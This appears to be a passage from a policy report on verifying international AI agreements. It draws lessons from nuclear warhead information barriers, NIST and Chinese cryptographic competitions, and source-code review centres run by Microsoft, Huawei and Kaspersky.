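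Another of the measures would affect whose chips a treaty has to cover. Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The United States currently allows some sales of the older H200. If Chinese data centres came to rely mainly on Chinese chips, American inspectors would have to decide how far to trust signed statements from chips that a rival had designed and made. The Cyberspace Administration raised the same problem about the H20.

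## Can a rival be persuaded to accept a closed or jointly built device?

Any device whose design one government withheld would raise doubts like China's about the H20. But governments have made such equipment easier to accept by showing a secret design to a few outsiders, letting the other side choose units at random, keeping equipment under joint guard, having the host build it to agreed requirements, or asking a third party to test it.

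### The experts who read Skipjack

In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let investigators with legal authority obtain the keys. The chip used Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher with an 80-bit key. Critics would not trust a cipher they could not examine, so the government let five outside cryptographers study it. In an interim report that July, they found no significant risk that anyone would break Skipjack with a shortcut attack, and said its strength did not depend on secrecy.

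They seem to have been right. After the NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998, academics quickly found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds, but nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher.

In 1994, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found a flaw in another part of the system, which the panel's report had not covered. He did not need to read the secret cipher to find it. Each call began with a field from which the government could recover the key. The receiving chip checked this field against a 16-bit checksum and refused to decrypt the call if they did not match. But a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a caller could try random fields until the chip accepted one. Skipjack would then still encrypt the call, but investigators could not recover the key from the field.

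In treaty terms, the panel provided certification by telling users that the cipher would protect their calls. But authentication failed, because users could deceive the government, which was supposed to be able to listen. A panel reviewing a verification device would have to examine the whole device for both sides.

A review panel would also need members whom both sides trusted. The US government chose the Skipjack panel, and its members could not publish the details behind their verdict. China would presumably want to appoint its own reviewers to a panel on an American device. If the United States agreed, its main rival would see the design, which would stay secret only from everyone else.

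### Equipment that treaties have used

Rivals have accepted each other's instruments when they could try them out together. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States delayed ratifying it, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough from a distance. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, scientists from each country took instruments to the other's test site and measured an explosion there. The Americans ran a cable down a hole near the bomb and estimated the size of the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up. The treaty came into force in December 1990 with a new protocol that allowed measurements of this kind.

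*If you can't trust then verify* describes another example, which lasted much longer. American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile. Russian inspectors monitored a factory in Utah in return.

New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed inspectors to use neutron detectors with commercial counters, mainly to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear. The two sides checked that the equipment responded to a known radioactive source, but they did little or nothing to detect tampering with the counter's software.

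States have therefore relied on electronics that nobody had proved to be free of backdoors. But these instruments collected little of the information the host most wanted to hide. A counter that confirms the absence of nuclear material reveals nothing about how to build a warhead, whereas a detector pointed at a real warhead could reveal the amount and arrangement of its plutonium.

### Devices for measuring warheads

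An information barrier is meant to solve this problem by taking the secret measurement and showing only an agreed result, such as a green or red light. Researchers have built prototypes since the late 1980s. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, review earlier prototypes and present their own. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, describe a newer one that has no processor.

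| Device | Builder | What the other side could inspect | Used in a treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US attribute system, 2000 | US national laboratories | Russian officials attended a demonstration | No |
| AVNG, shown in 2009 | A Russian weapons laboratory, with American support | A joint audience saw it measure plutonium samples | No |
| UK-Norway barrier, begun in 2007 | British and Norwegian researchers together | Anyone can read the circuit diagrams and software | No |
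| Apple IIe barrier, 2019 | Kütt and Glaser | Anyone can read the designs of the added circuits | No |
| Analogue barrier, 2026 | MIT and a US national laboratory | Anyone can read the full circuit design | No |

The AVNG came out of the Trilateral Initiative, in which the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked from 1996 to 2002 on ways to verify plutonium from weapons. According to Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, the device checked whether an object contained plutonium, whether it held more than 2 kilograms, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as it is in weapons-grade material. The parties could agree on these thresholds without Russia revealing the actual values.

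A device is much easier to certify when the host builds it, as Russian scientists did with the AVNG, because the host knows what is in it. The inspectors then have to make sure that its verdicts are correct. At the demonstration in Sarov in June 2009, the operators ran the AVNG in secure and open modes, using reference samples of several kilograms of plutonium. When a sample is not secret, inspectors can compare the device's verdict with the underlying data. But this comparison cannot rule out a hidden switch that changes the verdict only when the host presents a fake warhead.

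American scientists had the opposite problem when they showed their own system to Russian officials at Los Alamos in August 2000. The system checked six properties of plutonium. According to Kütt and Glaser, it used four computers to collect the data and a fifth to combine them, so Russian inspectors would have had a lot of hardware to authenticate.

No treaty ever called for such a device, so neither of these failed under one. The Americans and Russians had planned to use such measurements at Mayak, a Russian storage site, to confirm that the plutonium there came from weapons. Yan and Glaser report that Russia eventually decided to convert the plutonium into unclassified forms before storing it there, so inspectors could no longer tell whether it had come from warheads. Kowitt and colleagues note that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantling of nuclear weapons under an agreement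 with another.

The UK-Norway information barrier shows that publishing the design is not enough to get a device into use either. Britain and Norway developed it together, the first such collaboration between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. Researchers practised on a mock bomb containing cobalt-60 and sodium-22 instead of plutonium, so they could work on the technical problems without discussing secrets. A later prototype was designed to measure the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. However, Britain and Norway are allies, so the project could not show whether joint design would overcome suspicion between rivals.

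In 2011 a Chinese nuclear weapons institute completed its own information barrier, which checks six properties of plutonium, much like the American system. Yan, of that institute, and Glaser, of Princeton, say that almost every nuclear-armed state has experience designing such barriers, but that there are no common standards. They want an international network of laboratories to agree on which properties to measure, create a reference object on which everyone can test their devices, and jointly design a barrier that inspectors can authenticate. This is a more specific proposal for joint hardware than Chinese scholars have made for AI.

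### Choosing at random and guarding together

Random selection can protect against a supplier who does not know which unit the other side will use. Between 2005 and 2008, American engineers built a new attribute system from ordinary commercial parts. They bought the parts without revealing what they were for and chose among them at random, so a manufacturer would have had to sabotage every unit it sold. But the system ran on Windows XP, which neither side could have checked completely.

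Kowitt and colleagues describe a stricter procedure. The inspector supplies *n* identical devices, the host takes *n* − 2 of them apart, and the two sides use the remaining pair interchangeably. They put the chance of an undetected malicious substitution at

*p* = 2 / [*n*(*n* − 1)],

which is about 2% for ten devices and 0.02% for a hundred.

This is the chance that one particular pair of devices survives, so it assumes that the inspector can cheat only by altering two devices that both escape destruction. That may be reasonable if the two survivors measure the same object and any difference between them would expose the cheating. But a single altered device might be enough to leak a secret, and the chance that it survives is 2/*n*, or 20% for ten devices and 2% for a hundred. The host would therefore need many more devices than the formula implies to protect itself from leaks, and would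 still have to recognise an altered device after opening it.

Once the two sides have chosen a device, neither can let the other have sole control of it. Arms-control specialists classify equipment by who last had sole control of it. If a host buys a commercial detector and has it ready when the inspectors arrive, the inspectors have to treat it as the host's device, whoever made it.

Joint custody matters even more for devices that compare warheads with a stored measurement of a genuine one, known as a template. The host cannot let the inspector take the template home because it contains design secrets, and the inspector needs to be sure that the host hasn't altered it between visits. Sandia addressed this by putting the sensitive data and software in a sealed case that both sides could inspect. A tag made of reflective particles over a weld identifies the case and shows whether anyone has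 opened it.

### Old and simple electronics

Kütt and Glaser tried to make the electronics simple enough for both sides to understand. Their barrier uses an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s, whose 6502 processor has only 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed the processor, reconstructed its whole circuit and built a working copy from separate transistors. The processor's age is also reassuring, because someone designing it in the 1970s could hardly have hidden a switch in it to defeat a warhead inspection that nobody had yet planned.

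The Apple IIe sorts gamma rays from the object into 12 ranges of energy and compares the number in each, *M*, with the number in the template, *T*:

χ² = Σ (*M*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ)² / *T*ᵢ.

If the template has 10,000 gamma rays in one range and the new object has 10,300, that range adds 9 to the total. The object passes if the total is below an agreed limit. Kütt and Glaser used cobalt-60 as the genuine object and added a little caesium-137 to make the fake. They measured each 150 times, and a limit of 100 clearly separated the two. A measurement takes two to three minutes, and the whole program is about 4,000 bytes.

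A company still makes the 6502, so a cheat could pass off a new, altered chip as an old one. Inspectors would have to confirm each chip's age or compare its circuit with the known one. Kütt and Glaser planned to examine the chips with high-resolution X-rays.

Kowitt and colleagues object that even an old computer has software that somebody must authenticate. They therefore built a barrier from about 500 separate parts, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to X-ray or test individually. A neutron source fires short pulses at an object, and a detector counts the neutrons that get through. Slower neutrons arrive later, and uranium-235 absorbs many of those that would arrive about 56 microseconds after the pulse. A capacitor in the barrier charges at a steady rate after each pulse, so its voltage shows how much time has passed. The circuit uses this voltage to block every signal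 outside two agreed periods, one for neutrons that uranium-235 absorbs strongly and one for neutrons that it does not.

In the test, the ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of about six standard deviations. Only 15 of the parts ever carry the raw signal, so the host can look for leaks mainly in those.

Even these two counts might reveal something, so the host puts a foil of secret thickness in the beam. Suppose half the neutrons get through the warhead and 60% of those get through the foil. The inspector sees that 30% got through both, but the result would be the same if 75% had got through the warhead and 40% of those through the foil. Using the same foil for a genuine warhead and a suspect one lets the inspector compare them without learning the properties of either.

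The test was much easier than a real inspection. The uranium samples had simple shapes, and the researchers did not test whether the barrier could detect a fake with the right material in the wrong arrangement. They also did not resolve how the two sides would authenticate the detector, cables and power supply. Someone could still substitute a malicious part, although the part would be easier to find than a few altered transistors in a modern chip.

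### Is it impossible to trust an electronic system?

To support the case against a shared processor, Cankaya's draft quotes "one review" as finding "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". The link beside the quotation leads to Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues (2016), *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, which is a research paper rather than a review. It proposes a way to verify warheads that protects their secrets without relying on electronics or software, so Kemp and colleagues had a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of electronic systems.

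Other researchers broadly agree, though, including some who still hoped to make electronics work. Kütt and Glaser wrote that after thirty years nobody had demonstrated a viable information barrier. By "viable" they meant that the host would let the device measure classified objects and the inspector would have high confidence in the result, which might require examining the device afterwards. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

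This is good evidence that a treaty should not depend on proving that a complex chip is clean. It is weaker evidence that states would refuse every such chip, since they accepted New START's counters without such proof. Whether they accept a device depends on how much it could reveal, how much they would lose if its readings were false, and what other evidence they have.

### How the IAEA tests its equipment

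The IAEA has long installed seals, cameras and detectors in facilities it does not own. It has outside specialists try to defeat new equipment before its inspectors rely on it. A detailed report on how to open a seal would help a state cheat, so the agency has a strong reason to withhold such reports from the states it inspects. To the extent that it withholds them, many governments already accept devices whose known weaknesses they cannot read about. This counts against the view that only a completely open device can win trust.

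Part of the explanation may be that the agency does not rely on any one device for its conclusions. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the agency compares a state's declarations with inspectors' findings and other information, including news reports and trade data. A state that defeated a camera would still have to keep its accounts consistent with the other evidence. The agency also monitors mostly civilian material, and the host state is usually a member. An American device in a Chinese data centre would have neither advantage.

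Confidential tests can also hide poor equipment. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020), written by specialists who test security devices for weaknesses, reports that they frequently find "security theater" in nuclear safeguards, meaning measures that look protective but do little against a determined adversary. They accept that such measures can be useful, but warn against mistaking them for real security or preferring them to it. A treaty could reduce this danger by giving the test reports only to the two governments. Both sides would then have the same information about the flaws the testers had found.

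### What carries over to AI data centres

The simplest AI verification devices are most like the nuclear ones. A power meter that takes one reading per second could use an old processor or none, and both sides could examine every part. Optical splitters are also simple enough to examine this way.

Such electronics are far too slow for a network tap. The 6502 runs at 1 million clock cycles per second, and the 400-gigabit link that Amodo tested can carry 50,000 bytes during each of those cycles. A tap for that link needs a modern chip, which brings back the problems that Kütt and Glaser were trying to avoid.

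AI devices would also have to work for much longer. Inspectors might measure a warhead for a few minutes with the host beside them, then lock the device away. A tap would have to run continuously for years in the host's building, which makes joint custody harder. It would also send out a steady stream of signed reports instead of an occasional light, leaving far more room for a hidden channel like the one Simmons found. And it might need updates as AI models and rules changed, whereas the analogue barrier is trustworthy partly because it is inflexible.

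In other respects, verification is easier for AI than for warheads. A host can take apart 98 network taps to choose two, because factories can make more. Cankaya's paired devices can also repeat an AI calculation, whereas nobody can copy a warhead so that each side has one to measure.

The political differences may matter more. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks calls the analogy between arms control and AI "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear treaties depended partly on both sides accepting that they were equally strong and vulnerable. A country that expects to win a lasting monopoly on advanced AI might see no reason to accept limits, however good the devices were. The article also cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one state can expose the other's vulnerabilities.

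Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, is more hopeful, concluding from the nuclear record that certain preparations could reduce the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements to a level states have managed before. But under the treaties states have verified, no device had to handle the host's most closely guarded secrets, as a tap on an AI data centre would.

Engineers could first test the devices on something that is not secret. Warhead researchers have had to use cobalt, thin sheets of uranium and mock bombs, and still lack the common test object that Yan and Glaser want. AI researchers already have one, because anyone can download a powerful open-weight model. American and Chinese engineers could run the same model in a shared laboratory and inspect all the data to check whether each device leaked anything or reported falsely. A device could still work correctly until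 it detected a secret model, so the two sides should make the test traffic look as much like real work as possible.

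## Open cryptographic competitions as a model

Rivals that test devices together need rules on who may take part, who decides whether an attack worked and who is told about it. Cryptographers have developed such rules in open competitions, the best known of which are run by NIST, the US standards agency. People in many countries now rely on algorithms that NIST chose this way, even though it once approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator widely suspected of containing an NSA backdoor.

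### How NIST runs a contest

NIST publishes draft requirements, asks for comments, and then accepts entries from any country. In its contest for post-quantum algorithms, NIST required a complete specification, a design rationale and an explanation of every important decision. It publishes the entries, and anyone, including the competing teams, can try to break them. In *Round 1 Submissions*, NIST promises to post all relevant comments in full. At the end of each round, NIST drops the weaker entries and publishes its reasons.

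The contest to choose AES, the cipher that protects much of the internet's traffic, set the pattern for open cryptographic competitions. NIST announced it in January 1997, accepted 15 candidates in 1998 and then cut them to five finalists. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. According to Route Fifty's *NIST selects algorithm for a new Advanced Encryption Standard* (2000), NIST thought Rijndael had the best combination of security, performance, efficiency, implementation and flexibility. The NSA also took part, but NIST published the agency's report on the finalists' hardware performance in May 2000, before it chose the winner.

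| Contest | Entries | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| AES, a cipher | 15 accepted in 1998 | Rijndael won; standard in 2001 |
| SHA-3, a hash function | 64 submitted in 2008, 51 accepted | Keccak won in 2012; standard in 2015 |
| Post-quantum algorithms | 82 submitted in 2017, 69 accepted | 26 reached round two; first standards in 2024 |
| More post-quantum signatures | 50 submitted in 2023, 40 accepted | Nine reached round three in May 2026 |
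| China's new algorithms | 119 published in September 2026 | Public testing under way |

### Why outsiders trust the winners

The designers of AES and SHA-3 worked outside the US government. Rijndael, which became AES, came from Belgium, and the designers of Keccak, which became SHA-3, worked for European chip companies. An American agency could have got a backdoor into either only with the designers' help, or by finding a weakness that everyone else had missed and steering the choice towards that entry. The US government also depends on AES, which the NSA approved in 2003 for protecting classified information.

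Entrants have to explain their constants, which the NSA never did for Dual_EC_DRBG. Rijndael, for example, uses a table to replace each of the 256 possible bytes with another. A short formula generates the whole table, so anyone can recompute it, and the designers had little room to hide anything. But an explanation is not a complete safeguard. A designer with ten yes-or-no choices, each easy to justify, can produce 1,024 plausible constants. If a secret weakness affects one constant in 1,000, the chance that at least one of the 1,024 has it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 64%.

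Cryptographers gain reputation by breaking algorithms, whichever country they come from. In 2004 and 2005, the Chinese cryptographer Wang Xiaoyun and her colleagues published attacks on the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, which helped persuade NIST to hold the SHA-3 contest. The same incentive works outside NIST's contests, as in the LWE Challenge, a public set of puzzles in which solvers must recover secret numbers from equations whose answers contain small random errors. ML-KEM, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, relies on a version of this problem. Anhui News' *Chinese Team Breaks International Record in Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reported that a team from China Telecom's quantum company and two Shanghai universities solved two of the puzzles in August 2026 and set a record.

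### Entries that failed late

Researchers attacking a public design can take a long time to find a fatal flaw. The signature scheme Rainbow was a finalist in the post-quantum contest when Ward Beullens showed in February 2022 how to recover a key for its smallest version in a weekend on a laptop. That July, NIST advanced another entry, SIKE, to a fourth round. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

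Another attack on a candidate that had passed evaluation appeared in 2026. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) lists MQOM among the nine schemes that advanced after 18 months of evaluation. Three months later, *Full-Key Recovery and Forgery from One MQOM v2.1 Signature* (2026) described how to compute a working signing key from a single signature, using a method that applies to all 36 current versions of MQOM. HAWK, the scheme that Anthropic's model attacked in July, is also one of the nine.

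The contests worked as intended, since researchers broke these schemes before NIST had standardised any of them. But experts had studied Rainbow for more than 15 years before it was broken, which is a reason not to install a verification device as soon as it has survived one or two rounds of a contest.

Reviewers also examine the favourites much more closely than other entries. SpoC, a cipher that NIST eliminated before the final of an earlier contest on cryptography for small devices, had a simple flaw. When one version encrypted an empty message with no accompanying data, it skipped a scrambling step at the start, so an attacker could run the remaining steps backwards and read the key. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) reports that two Anthropic models independently found this attack, which nobody seems to have published before. AI should make it easier to review every entry thoroughly, at least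 when the entry is a text.

### What NIST changed after Dual_EC_DRBG

After the 2013 leaks, NIST asked a panel of outside experts to review its work. The panel advised in 2014 that NIST could listen to the NSA but needed enough cryptographers of its own to judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. In 2016 NIST adopted a written process for developing standards, with transparency and openness among its principles. The law still requires NIST to consult the NSA.

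A dispute over SHA-3 showed how little trust NIST had left. In August 2013, after Keccak had won the contest, NIST proposed lowering some of its security levels to make it faster. Keccak's designers supported the change. But news of the NSA's role in Dual_EC_DRBG broke within weeks, critics objected that NIST was weakening a design after the public had finished testing it, and NIST dropped the plan that autumn. A contest for a verification device would need a rule from the start that any change to the winning design triggers a new round of public testing.

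### Do contests create trust between rivals?

China has entered NIST's contests but has not adopted their results as its national standards. Its own algorithms include SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashing and SM4 for encryption. ICCS's *Introduction to Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program (NGCC)* (2026), from the Chinese institute responsible for these standards, explains that Chinese law limits such "commercial cryptography" to information that is not a state secret. Foreigners therefore lack the reassurance they have with AES, which the US government trusts with its own secrets. ISO still included five Chinese algorithms in international standards between 2018 and 2021, around the time it rejected Simon and Speck for general use.

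Chinese cryptographers have done fairly well in NIST's competitions. Yuchen Wang reports in *PQC in China and the development of PQC in Tongsuo* that a team mainly from the Chinese Academy of Sciences designed LAC, which reached the second round of the post-quantum contest. Jintai Ding, now at Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University, co-invented Rainbow, as well as UOV and SNOVA, which are still candidates for new signature standards. Wang also credits Ding with co-inventing ML-KEM. But Ding was working at an American university when Rainbow entered, so its success is weaker evidence of Chinese participation than LAC's.

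In February 2025, six months after NIST published its first post-quantum standards, China opened its own call for algorithms. Experts cited in The Quantum Insider's *China Launches Its Own Quantum-Resistant Encryption Standards, Bypassing US Efforts* linked the decision to fear of American backdoors and a wish for technological self-reliance. The wish for self-reliance might lead a government to hold its own contest even if it fully trusted NIST's, so the Chinese call does not prove that openness failed to convince Beijing. Wang Xiaoyun, now at Tsinghua University, also gave a technical reason in an interview, saying that Chinese experts had focused on a different type of algorithm (CSO Online, 2026). China reportedly expects to have its standards within three years.

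The Chinese rules resemble NIST's. ICCS invited worldwide comment on its draft requirements, encouraged international teams, and promised a report after each round. It also kept the right to modify the winners, a practice that drew criticism when NIST ran the SHA-3 competition. Guilin Wang (2025), a researcher with no connection to ICCS, announced the call on NIST's mailing list in *China has just released "Announcement on Launching the Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program (NGCC)"*. John Mattsson, another cryptographer, replied with detailed suggestions and asked whether ICCS would publish the comments it received, because he normally gives only public ones.

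Foreigners have helped to attack the entries. *NGCC Round 1* (Ivezic, 2026) reports 104 public findings in the first three days. An AI-assisted search found programming errors on the first day, and other researchers broke five designs outright on the second. Researchers at universities in Finland and China had compiled 556 findings after two months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). Chinese AI models helped find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical. AsiaOne doesn't break down the 119 entries by country, so it is hard to tell whether foreign designers trusted the contest enough to enter.

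Open contests have therefore given rivals shared evidence but have not led them to a joint decision. A Chinese cryptographer can accept an American's attack on a cipher because anyone can run it and see whether it works. But NIST chooses the American standards, and ICCS will choose the Chinese ones. Shared evidence may be enough if each side in a treaty uses its own devices, but if both use the same device, the contest also has to produce a decision that both governments accept, which neither NIST nor ICCS has had to do.

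### What changes when the entry is a device

A Chinese company that wants to use AES can read the standard and write its own version without buying anything American. Someone still has to check that each version works. By 2020 NIST's validation programme had approved more than 5,700 implementations of AES. The programme's tests feed in known data and compare the output with the right answer. Tests like these would suit the part of a network tap that hashes traffic, but they could easily miss a trojan that waits for a secret signal.

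A device contest could therefore choose a design, but the two sides would still have to supervise the factory, take samples apart and guard the units in the data centre. The contest's results would need to support this work, for example by including an approved chip layout and a list of attacks for inspectors to watch for.

Physical attacks are also harder to judge than attacks on an algorithm, most of which anyone with a computer can repeat. Someone who claims to have drilled through an enclosure without setting off the alarm may have destroyed the only evidence, and may not be able to repeat the attack.

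### A contest for a guarantee processor or a network tap

IFP's proposals from August 2026 are the most detailed starting point. The small prizes in its plan are modelled on ZPrize, which paid for faster cryptographic proofs. ZPrize entries were easy to judge because judges could check whether a proof was valid and time how long it took. Prizes for working out what a data centre is doing from its power use could be judged in the same way, by people who know the right answer. Neither kind of prize shows that a device is secure, because an unclaimed reward might only mean that nobody skilled enough tried.

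IFP's larger contest comes closer to testing security. Teams would propose verification systems, and judges and outside experts would look for weaknesses on paper before choosing finalists. Each finalist would get a development budget and an AI cluster using less than a megawatt. Teams could install any device in their own cluster, but would need the other team's consent to install one in its cluster. This rule gives each team a host's power to refuse, so teams would have to design devices that their opponents would accept.

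IFP's arrangements would be less convincing to China. CAISI could help run and judge the contest, but IFP also lists it as a possible competitor. IFP would rely on a 2010 law that lets US agencies hold prize competitions, which non-profits can fund and run. That law generally allows only US citizens, permanent residents and US-based organisations to win, so Chinese teams would probably need a separate, privately run contest.

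For a device meant for both countries, an organizer in a third country should run the competition and get both governments to agree on the requirements before anyone builds an entry. The requirements would have to define two kinds of successful attack. One team of attackers would play a cheating host, for example by making a tap skip some traffic or by extracting its signing key. Another would play a spying inspector who hides secrets in the tap's reports. Testing only one kind of attack might repeat the mistake of the Skipjack review, which covered one side's concerns and missed a flaw that mattered to the other.

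The two governments could name equal numbers of judges and agree on a few from elsewhere. Independent experts can work quickly. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic gave several cryptographers its new results on lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM. Researchers set up the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) amid speculation about AI breakthroughs, as Otto (2026) described in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*. By 30 November the group had published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It found that the new quantum attack would need vastly more computing resources than older attacks on the current standards, but that improvements were likely. People could check this reasoning instead of relying on either Anthropic or the US government.

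Judges of a device would also have to watch attackers repeat their attack on fresh units chosen at random, and publish how often it succeeded. They shouldn't require it to succeed every time. An attack that works on half the units would succeed on all three units in a test only one time in eight, but it would still give a thief who needs to open a single device an even chance.

The attackers would need many units to destroy. If 20 teams received 50 each, the contest would use up 1,000. These would cost $100,000 if each were a separate $100 guarantee processor, but $30 million if the security features were inside AI chips worth $30,000 each. Organisers could follow the LWE Challenge and offer targets of increasing difficulty, such as enclosures with progressively finer mesh. They would then learn how far attackers could get, even if nobody opened the strongest one.

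Reputation may be enough to attract mathematicians, but people who physically attack hardware have to pay for microscopes and laboratory time, so the contest should offer them money. It should also pay for good reports of failed attacks. CIRG asked AI companies to reveal which systems had resisted their attacks and how much effort they had spent on each. The same information would help a government decide how far to trust a device that no one had broken.

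Judges could publish attacks on prototypes at once. If they confirmed a flaw in an installed device, they could tell both governments on the same day and publish it after a fixed period, with a longer period for flaws that require new hardware. The prizes should stay open after the contest has a winner. Since some flaws will surface late, the organisers should keep a second design ready, preferably one with different mathematics and a different kind of enclosure. A replacement would otherwise take years. AES took almost five years from announcement to standard, and the first post-quantum standards appeared nearly seven years after the entries came in.

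## Source-code review centres as a middle path

A company can let a suspicious government's experts check its code for backdoors in a controlled room, without revealing the code to competitors or the public. Microsoft, Huawei and the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky have all made such arrangements, though mainly for software.

Companies differ in how much they let outside reviewers do with their source code. Microsoft's *Online Access to Source Code* describes a website where approved officials can read and search the code of Windows and other products but not change it. Kaspersky also gives read-only access, but visitors can compile the code and check that the result matches the product on sale, according to Security MEA's *Kaspersky expands its network of Transparency Centers*. Kaspersky's staff assist them, and the company can refuse a request on security grounds. Huawei went furthest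 by allowing all its source code to be held in a secure building in England, where reviewers tested its equipment on replicas of British phone networks.

Reviewers who cannot copy code can still remember it, so a ban on copying does much more to protect a program of several million lines than to hide a flaw that someone can describe in one sentence.

### Microsoft in China

Microsoft launched its Government Security Program in January 2003, with NATO and a Russian agency among the first members. *Microsoft Opens Source Code to Some Governments* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2003) reported that many saw the program as an attempt to stop security-conscious governments from switching to open-source software. China joined in February. Microsoft (2003) announced that a Chinese security certification centre had signed the agreement and that Bill Gates had briefed President Jiang Zemin on it.

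In September the certification centre opened a review laboratory in Beijing. Microsoft's *China Information Technology Security Certification Center Source Code Review Lab Opened* (2003) names seven other organisations that received access to Windows code there, including two government research institutes and several Chinese companies. The laboratory may not have had all the code, since Directions on Microsoft's *Government Access to Source Code Expanded* (2003) says governments had to visit Microsoft's campus to read the most sensitive parts.

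China was still a member in September 2004, when Redmond Channel Partner (2004) reported about 30 participants and Microsoft added the code for Office. Microsoft's announcements include no findings from the Chinese reviewers. Without published findings, outsiders cannot tell whether reading the code affected what the Chinese government bought, or whether price and politics mattered more.

### Huawei's centre in Britain

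Huawei's case is much better documented. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in November 2010 to examine equipment used in British phone networks. Huawei owned the centre, but Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, directed the appointment of its senior staff, and its reviewers needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers. An oversight board supervised the work from 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, chaired the board from 2016, with a Huawei executive as deputy. Auditors checked each year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering.

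*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) still concluded that the arrangement had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. In *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018), the board could offer only limited assurance of this, and it repeated that conclusion in 2019 with stronger criticism. The board published the 2018 and 2019 reports without a confidential annex. It had approved both unanimously, so even Huawei's representatives had accepted the findings.

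One problem was that reviewers could not show that the code they read was the code in the product. They first tried to match the two in 2011, but according to HCSEC Oversight Board (2020), this was impossible because Huawei's headquarters had been sending them only part of the code. Huawei seems to have supplied all of it from 2017, but compiling it still did not give consistent results. Engineers chose four products for a trial and had rebuilt one by the 2018 report. British operators could not install that version because it depended on other software versions they did not have.

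The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* traced the difficulty to the way Huawei built its software. The computers that compiled it contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some compilers could produce different results from the same code. In 2019, eight years after the first attempt, the centre verified matches for eight builds. The NCSC still doubted that the improvement would last, because Huawei was doing the matching as a special project for Britain instead of as part of its normal work.

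Reviewers also found poor engineering. In 2018 the centre's 38 staff reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to phone companies. One version of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions. Programmers had also given an unsafe memory-copying function a name containing the word "safe", which made the code harder to audit.

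The NCSC did not think the Chinese state had caused these defects, so Britain had found insecure equipment but not the sabotage critics feared. That distinction would matter less to a host installing a verification device, because an attacker can also exploit accidental defects.

Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* accepted the concerns and pointed to a $2 billion programme to improve the company's software. The board replied, in effect, that the programme had a budget but no detailed plan.

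### Why Britain stopped buying

British phone companies kept installing Huawei equipment despite the critical reports. In January 2020 the government still allowed this within limits, partly because the centre would continue its reviews. In July it banned operators from buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of the year and gave them until 2027 to remove what they had already installed.

Between those decisions, the United States tightened its sanctions on Huawei. Meyer (2020), in *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei’s 5G equipment*, described the ban as the government yielding to pressure from Washington and many Conservative MPs. RUSI's *The UK’s New Way on Huawei* instead emphasised that the sanctions had cut Huawei off from components it could not easily replace.

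The sanctions also made the reviewers' work harder, because Huawei had begun replacing American components and the centre would have needed much more hardware analysis to be equally confident in the new products. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) gives this loss of assurance as the reason for the NCSC's new advice. Years of bad findings had not led to a ban, so politics probably decided when Britain acted, but the technical reason was genuine.

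### Kaspersky's centres

The Trump administration ordered federal agencies to uninstall Kaspersky's software in September 2017, before the company had opened any review centres. Its founder, Eugene Kaspersky, had offered in July to show the US government the source code. The company announced a wider review programme in October, after reports that Russian spies had used its products to steal NSA secrets, according to Dark Reading's *Kaspersky Lab Offers Up its Source Code for Inspection* (2017).

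Kaspersky opened its first source-code review centre in Zurich in November 2018. Its *Global Transparency Initiative* says the company had built 11 by the end of 2023, including one in the United States. Visitors could examine every version of its software and every update to its threat database. The United States nevertheless banned Kaspersky's software in 2024.

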